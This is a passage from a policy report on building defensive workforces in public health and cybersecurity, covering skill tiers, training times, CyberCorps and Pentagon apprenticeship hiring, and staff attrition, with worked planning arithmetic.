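| Task | Teachable in days | Needs months of supervised practice | Needs years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview patients | Follow a script and record the answers | Persuade a reluctant patient to name contacts | Write the questions for an unfamiliar disease |
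| Notify contacts | Explain the exposure and give standard advice | Judge who is most at risk and handle refusals | Organise tracing in a prison or hospital |
| Look for links | Enter cases accurately | Notice that several patients visited the same place | Recognise a pattern that suggests a deliberate release |
| Find the source | Deliver questionnaires and sample kits | Inspect a site and interview its staff | Design the investigation and recommend closing the site |

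Far more of this work is open to beginners, which is why San Francisco was able to use librarians. Much of the "years" column is an epidemiologist's job. But the work in the middle column had a large effect on results during COVID-19, when many interviewed patients named no contacts. A recruit who can only read out a script will probably do little to get more patients to name contacts.

A planner can divide a headcount into skill levels using the share of hours that each kind of work takes. Suppose an epidemic requires 500 full-time equivalents (FTEs) of contact tracing. If 60% of the hours go on work teachable in days, 30% on work that needs supervised practice and 10% on work that takes years to learn, the department needs 300 beginners, 150 practised investigators and 50 experts.

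If the department can find only 30 experts, they can do the difficult tenth of the work for a team of 300. Another 200 recruits would make more calls, but nobody would have time for the hard cases they passed on. The department would do better to spend its money on borrowing 20 epidemiologists than on hiring those 200 recruits. Training recruits would also take some of the experts' time, so 30 experts could really support a team of fewer than 300.

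### No staffing numbers and few proficiency levels

The percentages in that example are invented because no framework supplies them. NIST lists the tasks of an incident responder but not how often they arise or how long they take. A planner has to get those figures from work records, or by asking a few teams to log their hours for a month. The number of statements listed for each role can't replace those figures. Defensive cybersecurity has 205 statements and incident response has 106, but a country does not necessarily need twice as many analysts as responders.

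Proficiency levels would help a planner decide who is ready for which work. In its 2022 report, NIST called existing efforts to measure proficiency "insufficient". It had consulted several federal agencies and found only one proficiency scale applied to the NICE Framework. That scale rates people by how much they know, how much supervision they need and how complicated a situation they can handle.

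NIST recommended adapting a scale from the SFIA Foundation, which maintains an international framework for digital skills. The scale has seven levels, from following instructions under close supervision to setting an organisation's strategy. In January 2026 NIST's *Identifying Proficiency* introduced a mapping of the work roles to these levels. The mapping, which the SFIA Foundation still labels a work in progress, places incident response at levels 2 to 5.

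Only two of the 41 roles in the mapping, systems administration and infrastructure support, start at level 1, and another nine start at level 2. The other 30 start at level 3 or higher, where people manage their own work and sometimes handle complex problems. If the mapping is roughly right, a country that trains thousands of beginners cannot yet place them in most security roles. The levels describe the responsibility a role usually carries, so an employer still needs a way to tell whether a particular person can do the job.

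### Whether certificates predict performance

Many employers rely on certificates for this. There seems to be very little published research that measures how well certificate holders do in security jobs. The certificates are not designed to show much about degrees of ability. NIST notes that ISC2, for example, defines proficiency as meeting or exceeding the exam's passing standard.

Research on hiring in general gives some guidance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, combined earlier studies and found that later job performance had a correlation of about 0.40 with job knowledge tests, 0.42 with structured interviews (in which every candidate answers the same questions) and 0.33 with samples of the actual work. With a correlation of 0.40, a candidate who scores in the top half on the test has about a 63% chance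 of performing in the top half at work, compared with 50% if the test were useless.

A certificate exam is a kind of job knowledge test, so it probably has some value. But an employer usually sees only that the candidate passed, perhaps years ago, which is much less informative than a recent score. Even if certificate holders perform better, studying for the exam may not be the reason, because ambitious people are more likely to take it.

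Experience is an even weaker guide. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of only 0.06 between experience before hiring and performance in the new job. Most of the studies counted only years or previous jobs, so this doesn't mean that a beginner can lead a complex investigation. But someone who has handled routine alerts for ten years may have learned little about unfamiliar attacks. The "years" columns above show how long people usually need to learn the work, and an employer should still test whether a candidate has learned it.

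Hiring based on a framework looks more promising, though it too lacks direct evidence. A federal working group took five NICE work roles, chose six to eight tasks from each and wrote interview questions with descriptions of what a good answer would include. Structured interviews like these do comparatively well in general. NIST doubted that anyone could write questions for every task and keep them up to date, but a country could start with the few roles it most needs to fill.

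A government could also test its hiring methods fairly cheaply. It could give 200 new responders the same simulated intrusion, then compare their performance, certificates and interview scores with their supervisors' ratings a year later. A health department could check whether disease investigators with training certificates get similar patients to name more contacts in interviews than those without.

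## How long it takes to train a defender

A contact tracer can start work after a few hours of training. A district health officer needs about three months to learn basic field epidemiology, and a specialist who will lead investigations needs about two years on top of a degree. Cybersecurity courses last from a week to four years, but there is much less evidence of what people can do afterwards. In both fields, a shortage of experienced staff to supervise beginners may hold a country back more than the length of the courses.

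### What the published times measure

New defenders take a course, then work under supervision before working alone. Some published training times cover only the course and others include the supervised work, so figures for similar jobs can differ by months even when the full training takes equally long.

*Implementation of a Nationwide Knowledge-Based COVID-19 Contact Tracing Training Program, 2020* (Ruebush and Dennison, 2022) describes a free online course for US contact tracers that took about three hours. The course taught the basic facts, and its designers expected health departments to add practice and mentoring. *California's COVID-19 Virtual Training Academy* (Brickley, Forster and colleagues, 2021) describes the state's course, which took about 20 hours over a week and included role-play. Local departments still had to teach recruits their own procedures afterwards.

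San Francisco's first 37 recruits for contact tracing, in April 2020, had three hours of training and began calling contacts on their own the same day, according to Martin, Kalra and colleagues (2023) in *Rapid and sustained contact tracing training for COVID-19 in San Francisco*. They already worked in global health at a university, which probably helped. In July the city added a period of supervised work. Recruits listened to an experienced tracer's calls for a four-hour shift, then made calls for another shift while an experienced tracer listened. For three more shifts they had an experienced colleague on hand to answer questions.

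Field epidemiology programmes count supervised work as training. About a quarter of the time goes on teaching and the rest on practice in the workplace, according to *Field Epidemiology Training Programs (FETP) in the Eastern Mediterranean Region and Bangladesh*. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of the Field Epidemiology Training Program-Frontline in Ethiopia* (Kebebew, Takele and colleagues, 2022) covers a three-month course for the district officers who collect disease reports and respond to outbreaks. The course has up to 14 days of classes and eight to ten weeks of fieldwork.

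Advanced programmes take longer. *Strengthening field epidemiology capacity in Canada* (Flint, Marcynuk and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one that places trainees in health departments for two years. The US Epidemic Intelligence Service, on which most other programmes are modelled, also lasts two years (CDC, *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update*, 2026). In cybersecurity, the US government's Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy was scheduled to run from April to mid-July 2019, according to PubKGroup, which covers government contracting.

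| Defender | Time | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact tracer, US online course | 3 hours | Course | Ruebush and Dennison |
| Contact tracer, San Francisco, April 2020 | 3 hours | Course, with work alone the same day | Martin and colleagues |
| Contact tracer, California | About 20 hours | Course | Brickley and colleagues |
| District surveillance officer, Ethiopia | 3 months | Course and supervised work | Kebebew and colleagues |
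| Advanced field epidemiologist, Canada | 2 years | Mostly supervised work | Flint and colleagues |
| Epidemic Intelligence Service officer | 2 years | Mostly supervised work | CDC |
| Laboratory technician | 2 years | Course | Usual US degree |
| Laboratory scientist | 4 years | Course | Usual US degree |
| Security worker learning one new skill | About a week | Course | Usual commercial course |
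| Federal employee retraining in cybersecurity | About 3 months | Course | PubKGroup |
| Military cyber analyst | About 6 months | Course | Usual US entry-level course |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | At least 2,000 hours, or about a year | Mostly supervised work | US apprenticeship rules |
| Cybersecurity graduate | 4 years | Course | Usual US degree |

Only the San Francisco figure shows when people began to work alone, and they did so because the city couldn't wait rather than because they had been tested and found ready. For the other jobs, a planner has to check whether the figure includes a period of supervised work and add one if it doesn't.

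The training times also leave out the education and work experience people had before they started. The Canadian trainees had a graduate degree and had worked in public health for an average of 4.7 years. A country that started with school-leavers might need nine years to produce an equivalent epidemiologist, with six at university, at least one at work and two in the programme.

Recruitment takes time too. According to CDC's *Applying to be a Fellow*, applications for the Epidemic Intelligence Service opened in March 2026 for a July 2027 start. Those officers will finish in mid-2029, more than three years after applications opened, though they will work on real outbreaks for the last two years.

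### What contact tracers learned

Recruits learned the basic facts quickly. In San Francisco's second round of training, in April and May 2020, average test scores rose from 60% before the course to 87% after it. Martin and colleagues report a rise of 17 percentage points, but the difference between these scores is 27. Most of these recruits were librarians and other city employees. The first recruits, from global health, had less to learn and went from 83% to 90%. The comparison is rough because the test changed between groups and not everyone took it both times.

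San Francisco later had experienced tracers score a live call by each of 118 recruits, and 98% passed on their first attempt. This is better evidence that recruits could do the job than a written test. But another 75 recruits never took this assessment, and a test that nearly everyone passes doesn't help much in deciding who needs more practice. About 10% of those who took the written test failed it but started work anyway, with extra support, because the city wanted every recruit on the phones.

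Scores also rose in a study of about 4,500 people who took California's contact-tracing course. CLEAR's *Establishment and evaluation of a large contact-tracing and case investigation virtual training*, a June 2026 review from the US Labor Department, rated the evidence that the course caused the improvement as low, because the researchers had tested people only once before it and once after. That seems a little strict, since a librarian taking the course was unlikely to learn to work out quarantine dates that week any other way. The larger problem is that the study measured what trainees knew and how skilled they felt, not whether they could persuade a reluctant patient to name contacts.

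Westfall, Forster and colleagues (2022), in *Real World Feedback*, surveyed 8,141 people about three weeks after they had finished the California course. Of the 1,522 who replied, only 439 had started tracing. The share was 14% among state employees and 52% among county employees. County staff often worked for the departments that needed tracers, while most state staff had to be placed in one. For many recruits, finding a place to work evidently took longer than the training.

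Those who had started tracing felt fairly well prepared, rating themselves 4.0 out of 5 on average, though they were less sure about handling difficult situations (3.8). People without a bachelor's degree felt as well prepared as graduates. This is a weak reason to recruit people without degrees, because the ratings measure confidence rather than skill, and 37% of the group had done five interviews or fewer.

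The national online course had by far the largest enrolment, with 125,850 people registered and 90,643 finished by the end of 2020. Ruebush and Dennison could not measure how much participants learned, because they could retake the final test until they passed. Of 13,697 people who registered late in the year, 52% were working as tracers or case investigators. Counting everyone who finished the course as a tracer would therefore greatly overstate the workforce.

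### What field epidemiology graduates went on to do

Kebebew and colleagues compared 74 Ethiopian officers who had taken the three-month course with 76 from neighbouring districts who had not. The trained officers' districts submitted 92% of their weekly disease reports, compared with 84% in the other districts, and 87% of reports arrived on time, compared with 80%. Trained officers were also more likely to manage their data in a spreadsheet (87% compared with 47%). The groups did not differ in whether they had investigated cases of serious disease, because almost everyone had.

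The course probably accounts for only part of these differences. Although the researchers sampled officers at random, nobody had randomly assigned them to the course. The trained group had a year more experience, more degrees and more training of other kinds. The study also left out people who had dropped out of the course or left their jobs. Even so, better weekly reports could help a country notice an attack sooner, and three months is a fairly short time to spend on improving them.

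Ethiopia trained about 250 officers between December 2017 and March 2019, enough for a quarter of its districts. At that rate, it would need another four years to reach the rest, or longer if trained officers left. Courses can also overrun. *Evaluation of the first two Frontline cohorts of the field epidemiology training* (Collins, Diallo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first group's three-month course in Guinea ran from January to May 2017.

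In the Canadian evaluation, 24 of the 35 people who completed the two-year training between 2018 and 2023 answered the survey. All 24 had jobs, 18 as epidemiologists and most of the others as managers. As trainees, they had investigated an average of 6.6 outbreaks each, but individual totals ranged from one to 50. When asked about leading a large outbreak investigation across several regions, only seven of the 20 who answered felt very confident, and three did not feel confident at all.

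Canada chooses people who are already experienced and well qualified, so many would probably have become epidemiologists anyway. Flint and colleagues had no comparison group, so they couldn't measure how much the programme added. Other evaluations have similar problems. *Evaluating the impact of field epidemiology training programs* found that many published results were general statements, for example that a programme had met its objectives.

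Some trainees don't finish, so a country has to recruit more people than it needs. In India, 69 of 80 trainees (86%) acquired the core skills of a two-year programme, according to *Seven years of the field epidemiology training programme (FETP) at Chennai* (Bhatnagar, Gupte and colleagues, 2012). In Papua New Guinea, COVID-19 disrupted an advanced programme and only 17 of 30 trainees (57%) graduated, according to *Building epidemiological capacity to strengthen health systems*. To produce 50 graduates, a country would need to start with 58 trainees at India's rate and 88 at Papua New Guinea's.

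International health rules recommend at least one trained field epidemiologist for every 200,000 people. Canada, with about 40 million people, would need 200. Its programme produces about six a year, so training that many would take about 33 years even if none left. Canada also has epidemiologists who trained in other ways, but a country without them could not rely on such a small programme.

### Cyber retraining and apprenticeships

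About 1,500 federal employees applied for the 25 places at the Reskilling Academy, and agencies were asking for its graduates before the course had started. But good public figures on what the 25 students went on to do are hard to find, so the academy is weak evidence that three months of training can turn an office worker into a security analyst.

Even if all 25 had moved into security jobs, a planner couldn't have expected the same of ordinary recruits, because the academy could choose the most promising applicants. A lottery would have been more informative. Suppose there were 200 suitable applicants and the government picked 25 of them at random. If 15 of the 25 (60%) were doing security work two years later, compared with 35 of the other 175 (20%), the difference of 40 percentage points would be a fair estimate of the course's effect.

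Results for cyber apprenticeships are also scarce. *DOW Opens Applications for Cyber Apprenticeship Program* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Pentagon opened applications for a new scheme in July 2026. Graduates will earn industry certificates and qualify for civilian cyber jobs, but the scheme is so new that nobody has graduated yet. Apprenticeships do have an advantage over most courses because they include supervised work.

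Anyone who runs a training scheme should publish how many people start, finish and have a security job a year later, because only the last group adds to the workforce.

### What limits the number of trainees

California planned for up to 2,500 learners a week and recruited 104 part-time tutors, including students and retired health workers, who needed only four hours of training. An average of 520 learners a week attended in the first 16 weeks, so teachers were not the main constraint. Teaching an incident responder requires much more expertise, but retired specialists could do some of it without taking staff from existing teams.

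Supervisors are harder to find because they must already be doing the job. In San Francisco, most experienced tracers were too busy to let recruits shadow them, and a handful did most of the supervising. Listening to one shift of calls by each of 100 recruits would take 400 hours, or about 12 weeks of one tracer's productive time. Supervision takes far more time for jobs that take months to learn.

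Suppose an organisation with 100 experienced staff takes on 100 trainees, and each trainee takes a fifth of an experienced person's time for six months. The organisation immediately loses 20 FTEs of its experienced staff's own work. If trainees do nothing useful for three months, a fifth of an experienced person's work for the next three and three fifths for the rest of the year, its capacity changes as follows:

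| Period | Experienced staff's own work (FTEs) | Trainees' work (FTEs) | Total (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Months 1–3 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Months 4–6 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Months 7–12 | 100 | 60 | 160 |

The organisation averages 125 FTEs over the whole year, so 100 trainees have added 25. If half of them leave after six months, the gain is only 10. If an attack came in the second month, the organisation would be weaker than if it had trained nobody, although it could suspend the training until the emergency was over.

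A smaller intake would reduce that risk. This formula gives the number of trainees an organisation can take at one time:

trainees = experienced staff × share of their time they can spare ÷ share of a person's time each trainee needs

If the 100 experienced staff can spare a tenth of their time, they can supervise 100 × 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 50 trainees at once. Training two groups of 50 in turn would take as much supervision in total as training 100 together, and would always leave at least 90 FTEs for the experienced staff's own work. But half of the trainees would be ready six months later. A country that expects a serious attack within a year might prefer to train all 100 together, while one that is already dealing with attacks probably can't spare that much staff time.

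Trainees also need somewhere to practise. San Francisco built a copy of its tracing database and filled it with hundreds of fictional people so recruits could make mistakes safely. In cybersecurity, trainees can practise against simulated attacks on an isolated network called a cyber range. A range can run the same intrusion for every trainee, but practice in real outbreaks depends on which ones occur during training. Some of Canada's trainees spent so much of their two years on COVID-19 that they got little practice in ordinary outbreak investigation, and one still felt "like an imposter".

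Some government jobs also require a security clearance, which involves a background check. If an eight-month check starts at the same time as a six-month course, the graduate will wait two months for a classified job. Starting the check earlier would shorten the wait, and the government could give graduates unclassified work in the meantime, but more teachers or a shorter course would not get them into classified jobs any sooner.

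### The US plans of 2026

The White House wants to set up a national cyber academy. In March 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said it would "knit together" the government's existing cyber programmes rather than be a physical school, the government technology site MeriTalk reported. He also wanted routes into the field that don't require a four-year degree. The plan included what CyberScoop described as a "foundry" and an "accelerator", which would use private money to develop and spread new technology. Cairncross promised details soon.

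In September he was still outlining plans for an academy, which by then was to combine venture capital and other private initiatives with a service component (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House plans to take water cyber pilot into other sectors*). Coordinating existing programmes could reduce duplication, but it won't train many more people unless the government also pays for more places and supervisors. Until it does, planners should not count on extra graduates from the academy.

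The Pentagon's plan is more definite. Mark Gorak, a senior official in its technology office, said in November 2026 that training for all the department's cybersecurity roles would include AI as a "fundamental requirement" (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). He put the department's cyber workforce at about 240,000 and its shortage at 24,000.

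The new requirement could make that shortage slightly worse at first. If the 240,000 includes the vacancies, about 216,000 people are in post. Giving each of them a 40-hour AI course would take as much time as about 5,000 full-time staff work in a year, equivalent to a fifth of the shortage. That may well be worthwhile, because staff who use AI well could make up the time within months, even at the modest productivity gains measured so far. But it would be sensible to spread the courses over several years and start with the people who will use AI most.

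The Pentagon also plans to test applicants on a cyber range, where they will have a strict time limit and be allowed to use AI. "I want to know if you can do the job today," Gorak said. Such a test would measure job readiness much more directly than a certificate does, and could show whether someone can skip part of the training. The Pentagon might also test how well people work without AI tools, since attackers or an outage could disable them.

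### Whether AI can shorten training

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which an AI tutor or assistant shortened the training of security or public health staff. Microsoft's trial of its security assistant comes closest, but it measured what novices could do with the tool's help, not what they had learned. An assistant might let beginners do useful work sooner but leave them unable to notice its mistakes.

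AI has so far given students more to learn. *Cybersecurity education in the AI era* (Geller, 2026) reports that colleges are starting courses in AI security and that the older basics remain valuable. Some companies use AI to write practice phishing emails tailored to each employee. The same method could give trainee analysts any number of realistic alerts, or give trainee contact tracers simulated patients who refuse to name their contacts.

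If AI tutors halved the supervision each trainee needs, the initial loss of supervisors' time in the earlier example would fall from 20 FTEs to 10. A training centre could measure the effect by randomly giving half of its trainees an AI tutor and recording how many hours of supervision each person needed before an examiner judged them ready to work alone. The final test should include some tasks without AI, to check that the trainees had learned to do the work themselves.

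## Getting trained people into posts

Training adds defenders only when employers hire the people who finish. If 500 people complete a course but employers have money for only 300 new posts, at most 300 will start work, and training another 100 would not raise that number. A planner therefore needs to know both how many posts are funded and how many trained people can get through the hiring process, because the smaller number limits how many start work. In US government cybersecurity, there have recently been fewer funded posts for beginners than trained beginners who could get through hiring.

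### From graduation to the first day

An employer needs a budget for the post before it can advertise. It then chooses an applicant and makes an offer. For many government jobs, investigators check the recruit's background before anyone can set a start date. Some people drop out at every step, and the losses compound. If 80 of 100 graduates get an offer, 90% of those pass the background check, and 90% of those who pass still want the job months later, about 65 start work.

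| Step | What can go wrong | Recent US example |
|---|---|---|
| Funded post | A hiring freeze or a missing budget | One agency cancelled about 100 planned internships in 2026 |
| Application | Far more applicants than places | More than 15,000 people applied for a Pentagon apprenticeship |
| Selection and offer | Slow procedures | Pentagon civilian cyber hiring took 79 days on average |
| Clearance | A long investigation, or a refusal | No figure for these schemes |
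| Start date | The employer withdraws, or the recruit finds other work | Agencies withdrew offers from February 2025 |

The 79-day figure comes from Mark Gorak, the Pentagon official who now wants to test applicants on a cyber range. MilitarySpot, a military news site, quoted him, probably in 2023 or 2024. Including jobs filled under special hiring powers brought the average down to about 73 days, which he said was well below the department's overall average. It isn't clear when the count started or whether it included the time taken for security clearance.

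### CyberCorps

CyberCorps Scholarship for Service is the US government's main scheme for hiring cybersecurity graduates. It pays for up to three years of a degree, with a living allowance, and graduates then work in a government security job for as long as the scholarship lasted. If they don't start a qualifying job within 18 months, the scholarship becomes a loan, with interest from the day they received it. At least 70% are supposed to join federal executive agencies, which can hire them without the usual open competition.

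The National Science Foundation's *CyberCorps® Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (January 2026) gives a placement rate of 95.3%, or 4,724 of 4,959 graduates since 2001. The 4,959 excludes 410 recent graduates who were still looking for work in October 2025. Counting them lowers the rate to 88%. Some will have found jobs since, but all 410 had graduated within the previous 18 months, so the rate for recent classes alone must have been well below 88%.

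Placement used to be fairly quick. Among scholars who first found work between 2015 and October 2025, 55% did so within three months and another 26% within six. The average wait was about four and a half months, estimated from the midpoints of the published bands. At that average, the government lost about 37 full-time equivalents of work in the first year for every 100 graduates who eventually got a job.

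The graduates' ability doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. In a federal evaluation, 72% of supervisors rated them above other graduates in similar positions. About 14% of those who had recently finished their service said they had needed remedial training, a small share for people in a first job.

The trouble began with the federal hiring freeze of January 2025. From February, agencies including NASA and the health department withdrew job offers, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes*. Demand may have been weakening before the freeze. At the CyberCorps job fair in early January, 946 students met 338 agency representatives, compared with 835 students and 426 representatives a year earlier. In August, administrators told colleges that they had cancelled the next fair.

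Students could do little about this. In July 2025 administrators advised them to "get creative" and reminded them that jobs with government contractors would not count. One student expected to owe $150,000 on top of more than $100,000 of earlier debt. A former White House official quoted by Route Fifty warned that professors might become reluctant to nominate students, which could hurt recruitment long after the freeze ended.

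In late 2025 the government's personnel office, OPM, announced a "mass deferment" of scholars' deadlines for finding jobs, to begin after that autumn's government shutdown. CISA, which had lost many staff, then planned about 100 internships for the summer of 2026. In April 2026 it cancelled them because its parent department had gone about two months without funding from Congress. A CISA official apologised to students for disrupting their plans for the second year running, according to Government Executive's *CyberCorps summer internships canceled by cybersecurity agency amid DHS funding lapse*. Scholars must complete an internship as well as find a job, so the cancellation set them back on both requirements.

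That spring, an OPM official still expected the agency to place nearly all eligible participants "within the next couple months", according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*. No public figures seem to show whether OPM did so, or how many students received a deferment. The programme resumed enrolling new students in January 2026 after a pause the previous autumn, so more graduates will soon be looking for the same posts.

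The programme has added AI to its subject and changed its name to CyberAICorps. Colleges can now get funding to teach students how to use AI in cybersecurity and how to protect AI systems. The National Science Foundation describes new goals and courses but no AI test that every student must pass. The new courses will probably make graduates more useful, but they would not have helped them get posts at agencies that had stopped hiring.

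A planner who assumed 95 new staff from every 100 CyberCorps graduates would have been about right for most of the programme's history and badly wrong in 2025. Extending the deadline automatically during a hiring freeze would at least stop students being penalised for a decision the government made. The government could also accept work at a hospital or water company while the freeze lasted. Federal agencies would lose those graduates for a time, but the graduates would remain in the country's defensive workforce.

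### What 15,000 applications show

The Pentagon had no difficulty attracting beginners to the cyber apprenticeship it opened in July 2026, which drew over 15,000 applications. Graham (2026), in *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*, reports that more positions were to follow. According to the official advertisement, USAJOBS's *DoW Cyber Apprenticeship Program* (2026), applications opened on 2 July and closed on 13 July, four days early. Applicants needed no degree but had to be US citizens and able to get a security clearance. The pay was $22,584 for a year of full-time work, or about $11 an hour.

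Some accounts make the response look even larger by treating inquiries as applications. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, counted more than 70,000 inquiries before applications opened. An inquiry may be only an email asking when applications open, but a commentator quoted by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, called these 70,000 "applicants" and took them as proof that "the talent is there".

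The applications are better evidence, because thousands of people were willing to spend a year learning cyber defence on low pay with no guarantee of a permanent job. That makes it hard to argue that too few Americans want to enter the field. The applications are much weaker evidence of how many of these people could do the work, because applying took little effort and the scheme required no experience.

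Choosing well from such a large pool is hard because even a fairly accurate test can pass more weak candidates than good ones. Suppose 5% of 15,000 applicants, or 750 people, would become good analysts, and a test passes 80% of them but also 10% of everyone else. It would pass 600 good candidates and 1,425 weaker ones, so only 30% of those who passed would be good. Adding a second, equally accurate test whose errors were independent of the first's would raise the share to 77% among those who passed both. The Pentagon's plan to test people on realistic tasks could help a great deal, though complete beginners would need tests of how well they learn rather than what they already know.

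The number of places matters more than the number of applicants. The Pentagon did not say how many apprentices it would hire, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon opens application window for paid cyber apprenticeships*. An undated Department of Defense funding request for the scheme planned for 20 apprentices and 10 mentors. The final number may be higher, but if it is 20, there were at least 750 applicants for each place, and the scheme would fill less than 0.1% of the 24,000 vacancies that Gorak described in Vincent's article.

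A second round of applications, for posts at US Cyber Command and a Pentagon data centre, closed on 24 July. The Department of War's *Cyber Apprenticeship Program* page then said that staff were reviewing candidates, but gave no decision date. Successful apprentices "may be eligible" for a permanent post after their year. The Pentagon should settle the funding for those posts before the apprentices start, as CyberCorps shows, especially because apprentices who drop out may have to repay the cost of their training.

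### Whether junior jobs are disappearing

Private employers could hire some of the people the government turns away, but many want experience. The best recent figures come from the AI Workforce Consortium's August report, Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026). It found that 28.5% of cybersecurity job postings in the G7 countries asked for AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier. Cisco founded the consortium with other technology companies. Its members include Google, IBM and Microsoft, which sell AI products and gain when employers think AI skills are essential.

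Over the same period, postings with a senior title grew by 65.0% and those with a junior title by 5.9%, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year*. But only about 6.7% of postings have a senior title and 0.7% a junior one. If there were 10,000 postings now, about 670 would be senior and 70 junior, and there would have been roughly 406 and 66 a year earlier. On that scale, about 600 of the 870 or so additional postings had neither word in the title, and some of those jobs may well suit beginners.

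These figures suggest that employers are adding experienced people faster than junior ones, but they don't show that junior jobs are vanishing. The consortium also found that even jobs advertised as entry-level often require senior skills. Hands-on experience with AI agents is difficult to get without a job, and 49% of the 8,000 security leaders in a Cisco survey said it was among the hardest things to find in entry-level candidates.

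The long-term worry is that AI does best at the work that used to train people. Many graduates start in a security operations centre, where they learn what an attack looks like by sorting alerts. If AI sorts the alerts, an employer has less reason to hire graduates, and may not notice the resulting shortage of experienced staff for years.

Suppose a country has 1,000 senior defenders and 10% leave each year. It needs 100 promotions a year to replace them. If promotion takes five years and half of all beginners stay that long, employers must hire 200 beginners a year. If they hire only 100, the number of senior defenders holds steady for five years, because people hired before the cut are still being promoted. Then promotions fall to 50 a year, and five years later the country has about 800 senior defenders. Even if employers then went back to hiring 200 beginners a year, the number would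 keep falling for another five years, to about 670.

That might not matter if AI made each senior person 1.5 times as productive, since 670 people could then do the work that 1,000 did before. But if the workload also grew by half, the country would be 330 people short and would need years to train them. Cutting junior hiring is safe only if productivity grows faster than the workload, and as of 2026 it probably hasn't.

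Others argue that junior jobs will change rather than disappear. Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, expects analysts to direct AI agents instead of processing alerts themselves. The *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), by the consultancy PwC, covered jobs of all kinds and found that the junior roles most exposed to AI were seven times as likely as the least exposed to call for traditionally senior skills such as leadership. So the jobs still exist, but newcomers may find them harder to get.

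This reply is probably right about the next few years, but it leaves open how new analysts will learn to check an AI agent's conclusions. They have to recognise mistakes, and people have mostly learned to do that through routine work. Employers could set some of that work aside for training. In the earlier example, a shared centre had 40 hours of alerts a day. If AI handled 90% of them, giving trainees a tenth of that share would provide 3.6 hours of practice a day, and the AI's answers could serve as a check on theirs.

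Universities can supply some of the practice too. The National Science Foundation reports that Oregon State University runs a security operations centre modelled on a teaching hospital. Students spend a year there under experienced staff, protecting schools, local governments and charities that have little security of their own and could not have hired the students themselves. Beginners therefore get to work on real incidents before they apply for a job. This approach still needs enough experienced people to supervise the students.

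### Hiring in public health

Health departments have a similar problem. A department usually needs approval to create a post before it can advertise it, and much of its money for new staff comes from time-limited grants. Comparable figures on how long this takes are hard to find, but some people who took California's contact tracing course waited weeks for a placement, even though they were already on the government payroll.

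Slow hiring reduces the amount of trained work a short grant can fund. If a two-year grant pays for an investigator, and the post takes six months to fill and the recruit three months to train, the department gets 15 months of trained work. A contractor who could start after one month and needed the same training would give it 20 months, a third more. By the end of the grant, though, a good investigator would be looking for the next job.

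This helps explain why US local health departments added contract workers so much faster than full-time employees during COVID-19. Some departments also got staff through the CDC Foundation, a charity that Congress created to support the CDC. The foundation hired these workers itself, so the departments avoided much of the local hiring procedure. Both routes are sensible in an emergency, but they leave a department with few permanent investigators once the money ends. The Dallas County layoffs of 2025 showed that this can happen quickly.

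Departments could save time and rely less on contractors by approving the posts in advance. In a quiet year, a department could set the job descriptions and salaries for 50 temporary tracers and keep a list of people who had passed the interview, then fill the posts when an outbreak began. It would need to contact the people on the list every few months, because many would move or take other work.

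Field epidemiology programmes avoid most of the delay by training people who already have posts. Ethiopia's three-month course trained serving district officers, who could use what they had learned as soon as they returned to work. Governments could do more of this in cybersecurity, for instance by retraining their own IT support staff. They would have to replace those staff, but IT support technicians are usually easier to hire than incident responders.

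## Keeping trained staff

A country can enlarge its defensive workforce by keeping more of its staff as well as by hiring. About a quarter of US state and local public health workers plan to leave their employer within a year, though past departures suggest that many will stay. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and has spent much of 2026 trying to replace some of them. There is little good evidence on what makes staff stay, partly because agencies that pay to retain them seldom measure the results.

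### How attrition limits a workforce

In the steady state, when a workforce has stopped growing:

staff = yearly hires ÷ attrition

A government that hires 600 defenders a year can sustain 2,400 of them if 25% leave each year, and 6,000 if 10% leave. To sustain 6,000 at the higher rate, it would have to hire 1,500 a year. Each year, the 900 extra recruits would need places on courses and supervision from experienced staff.

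In the long run, halving attrition adds as many people as doubling recruitment, but it works more slowly. With 2,400 staff and 25% attrition, doubling recruitment adds 600 people in the first year, while halving attrition keeps only 300 who would have left. A government that needs defenders within months, and can find trained ones, should therefore start by hiring.

Retention has a larger effect on experience than on headcount. If staff are equally likely to leave regardless of length of service, about 570 of the 2,400 staff will have at least five years' service, compared with about 3,540 of the 6,000. The larger workforce has two and a half times as many people but six times as many experienced staff, the people who can lead investigations and supervise trainees. In practice, newer staff are more likely to leave, so the exact numbers would differ.

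The growth is also slow. If attrition fell from 25% to 10% and hiring stayed at 600 a year, the workforce would grow from 2,400 to about 3,870 in five years and 4,750 in ten. A country that expects a crisis in two years will get only a small part of the benefit by then.

### Leaving an employer or leaving the field

For a whole country, the attrition rate in this formula should cover only people who leave the occupation or emigrate. Using employers' rates instead can greatly underestimate the future workforce. Suppose 1,000 people enter a country's cyber workforce each year, while 15% of staff leave their employer and 5% leave the field. The country will eventually have 20,000 defenders, but a planner who used the 15% rate would expect about 6,700 and might pay to train thousands of people the country didn't need.

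Moves between employers still cause problems. Posts stay empty while employers search, and new analysts have to learn an unfamiliar network. Moves can also take people away from the places that most need them. If banks hire analysts trained by water utilities, the water supply becomes less safe even though the country has as many analysts as before.

### Public health staff who plan to leave

The largest source on US public health workers is a survey called PH WINS. The de Beaumont Foundation, which also helped run the Staffing Up project, conducted the latest full round with an association of state health officials between September 2024 and January 2025. It received 56,595 replies, a response rate of 37%. *PH WINS 2024* (2024) reports that three quarters of respondents intended to stay with their agency for the next year, and that 32% in the previous round, in 2021, were considering leaving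 within a year.

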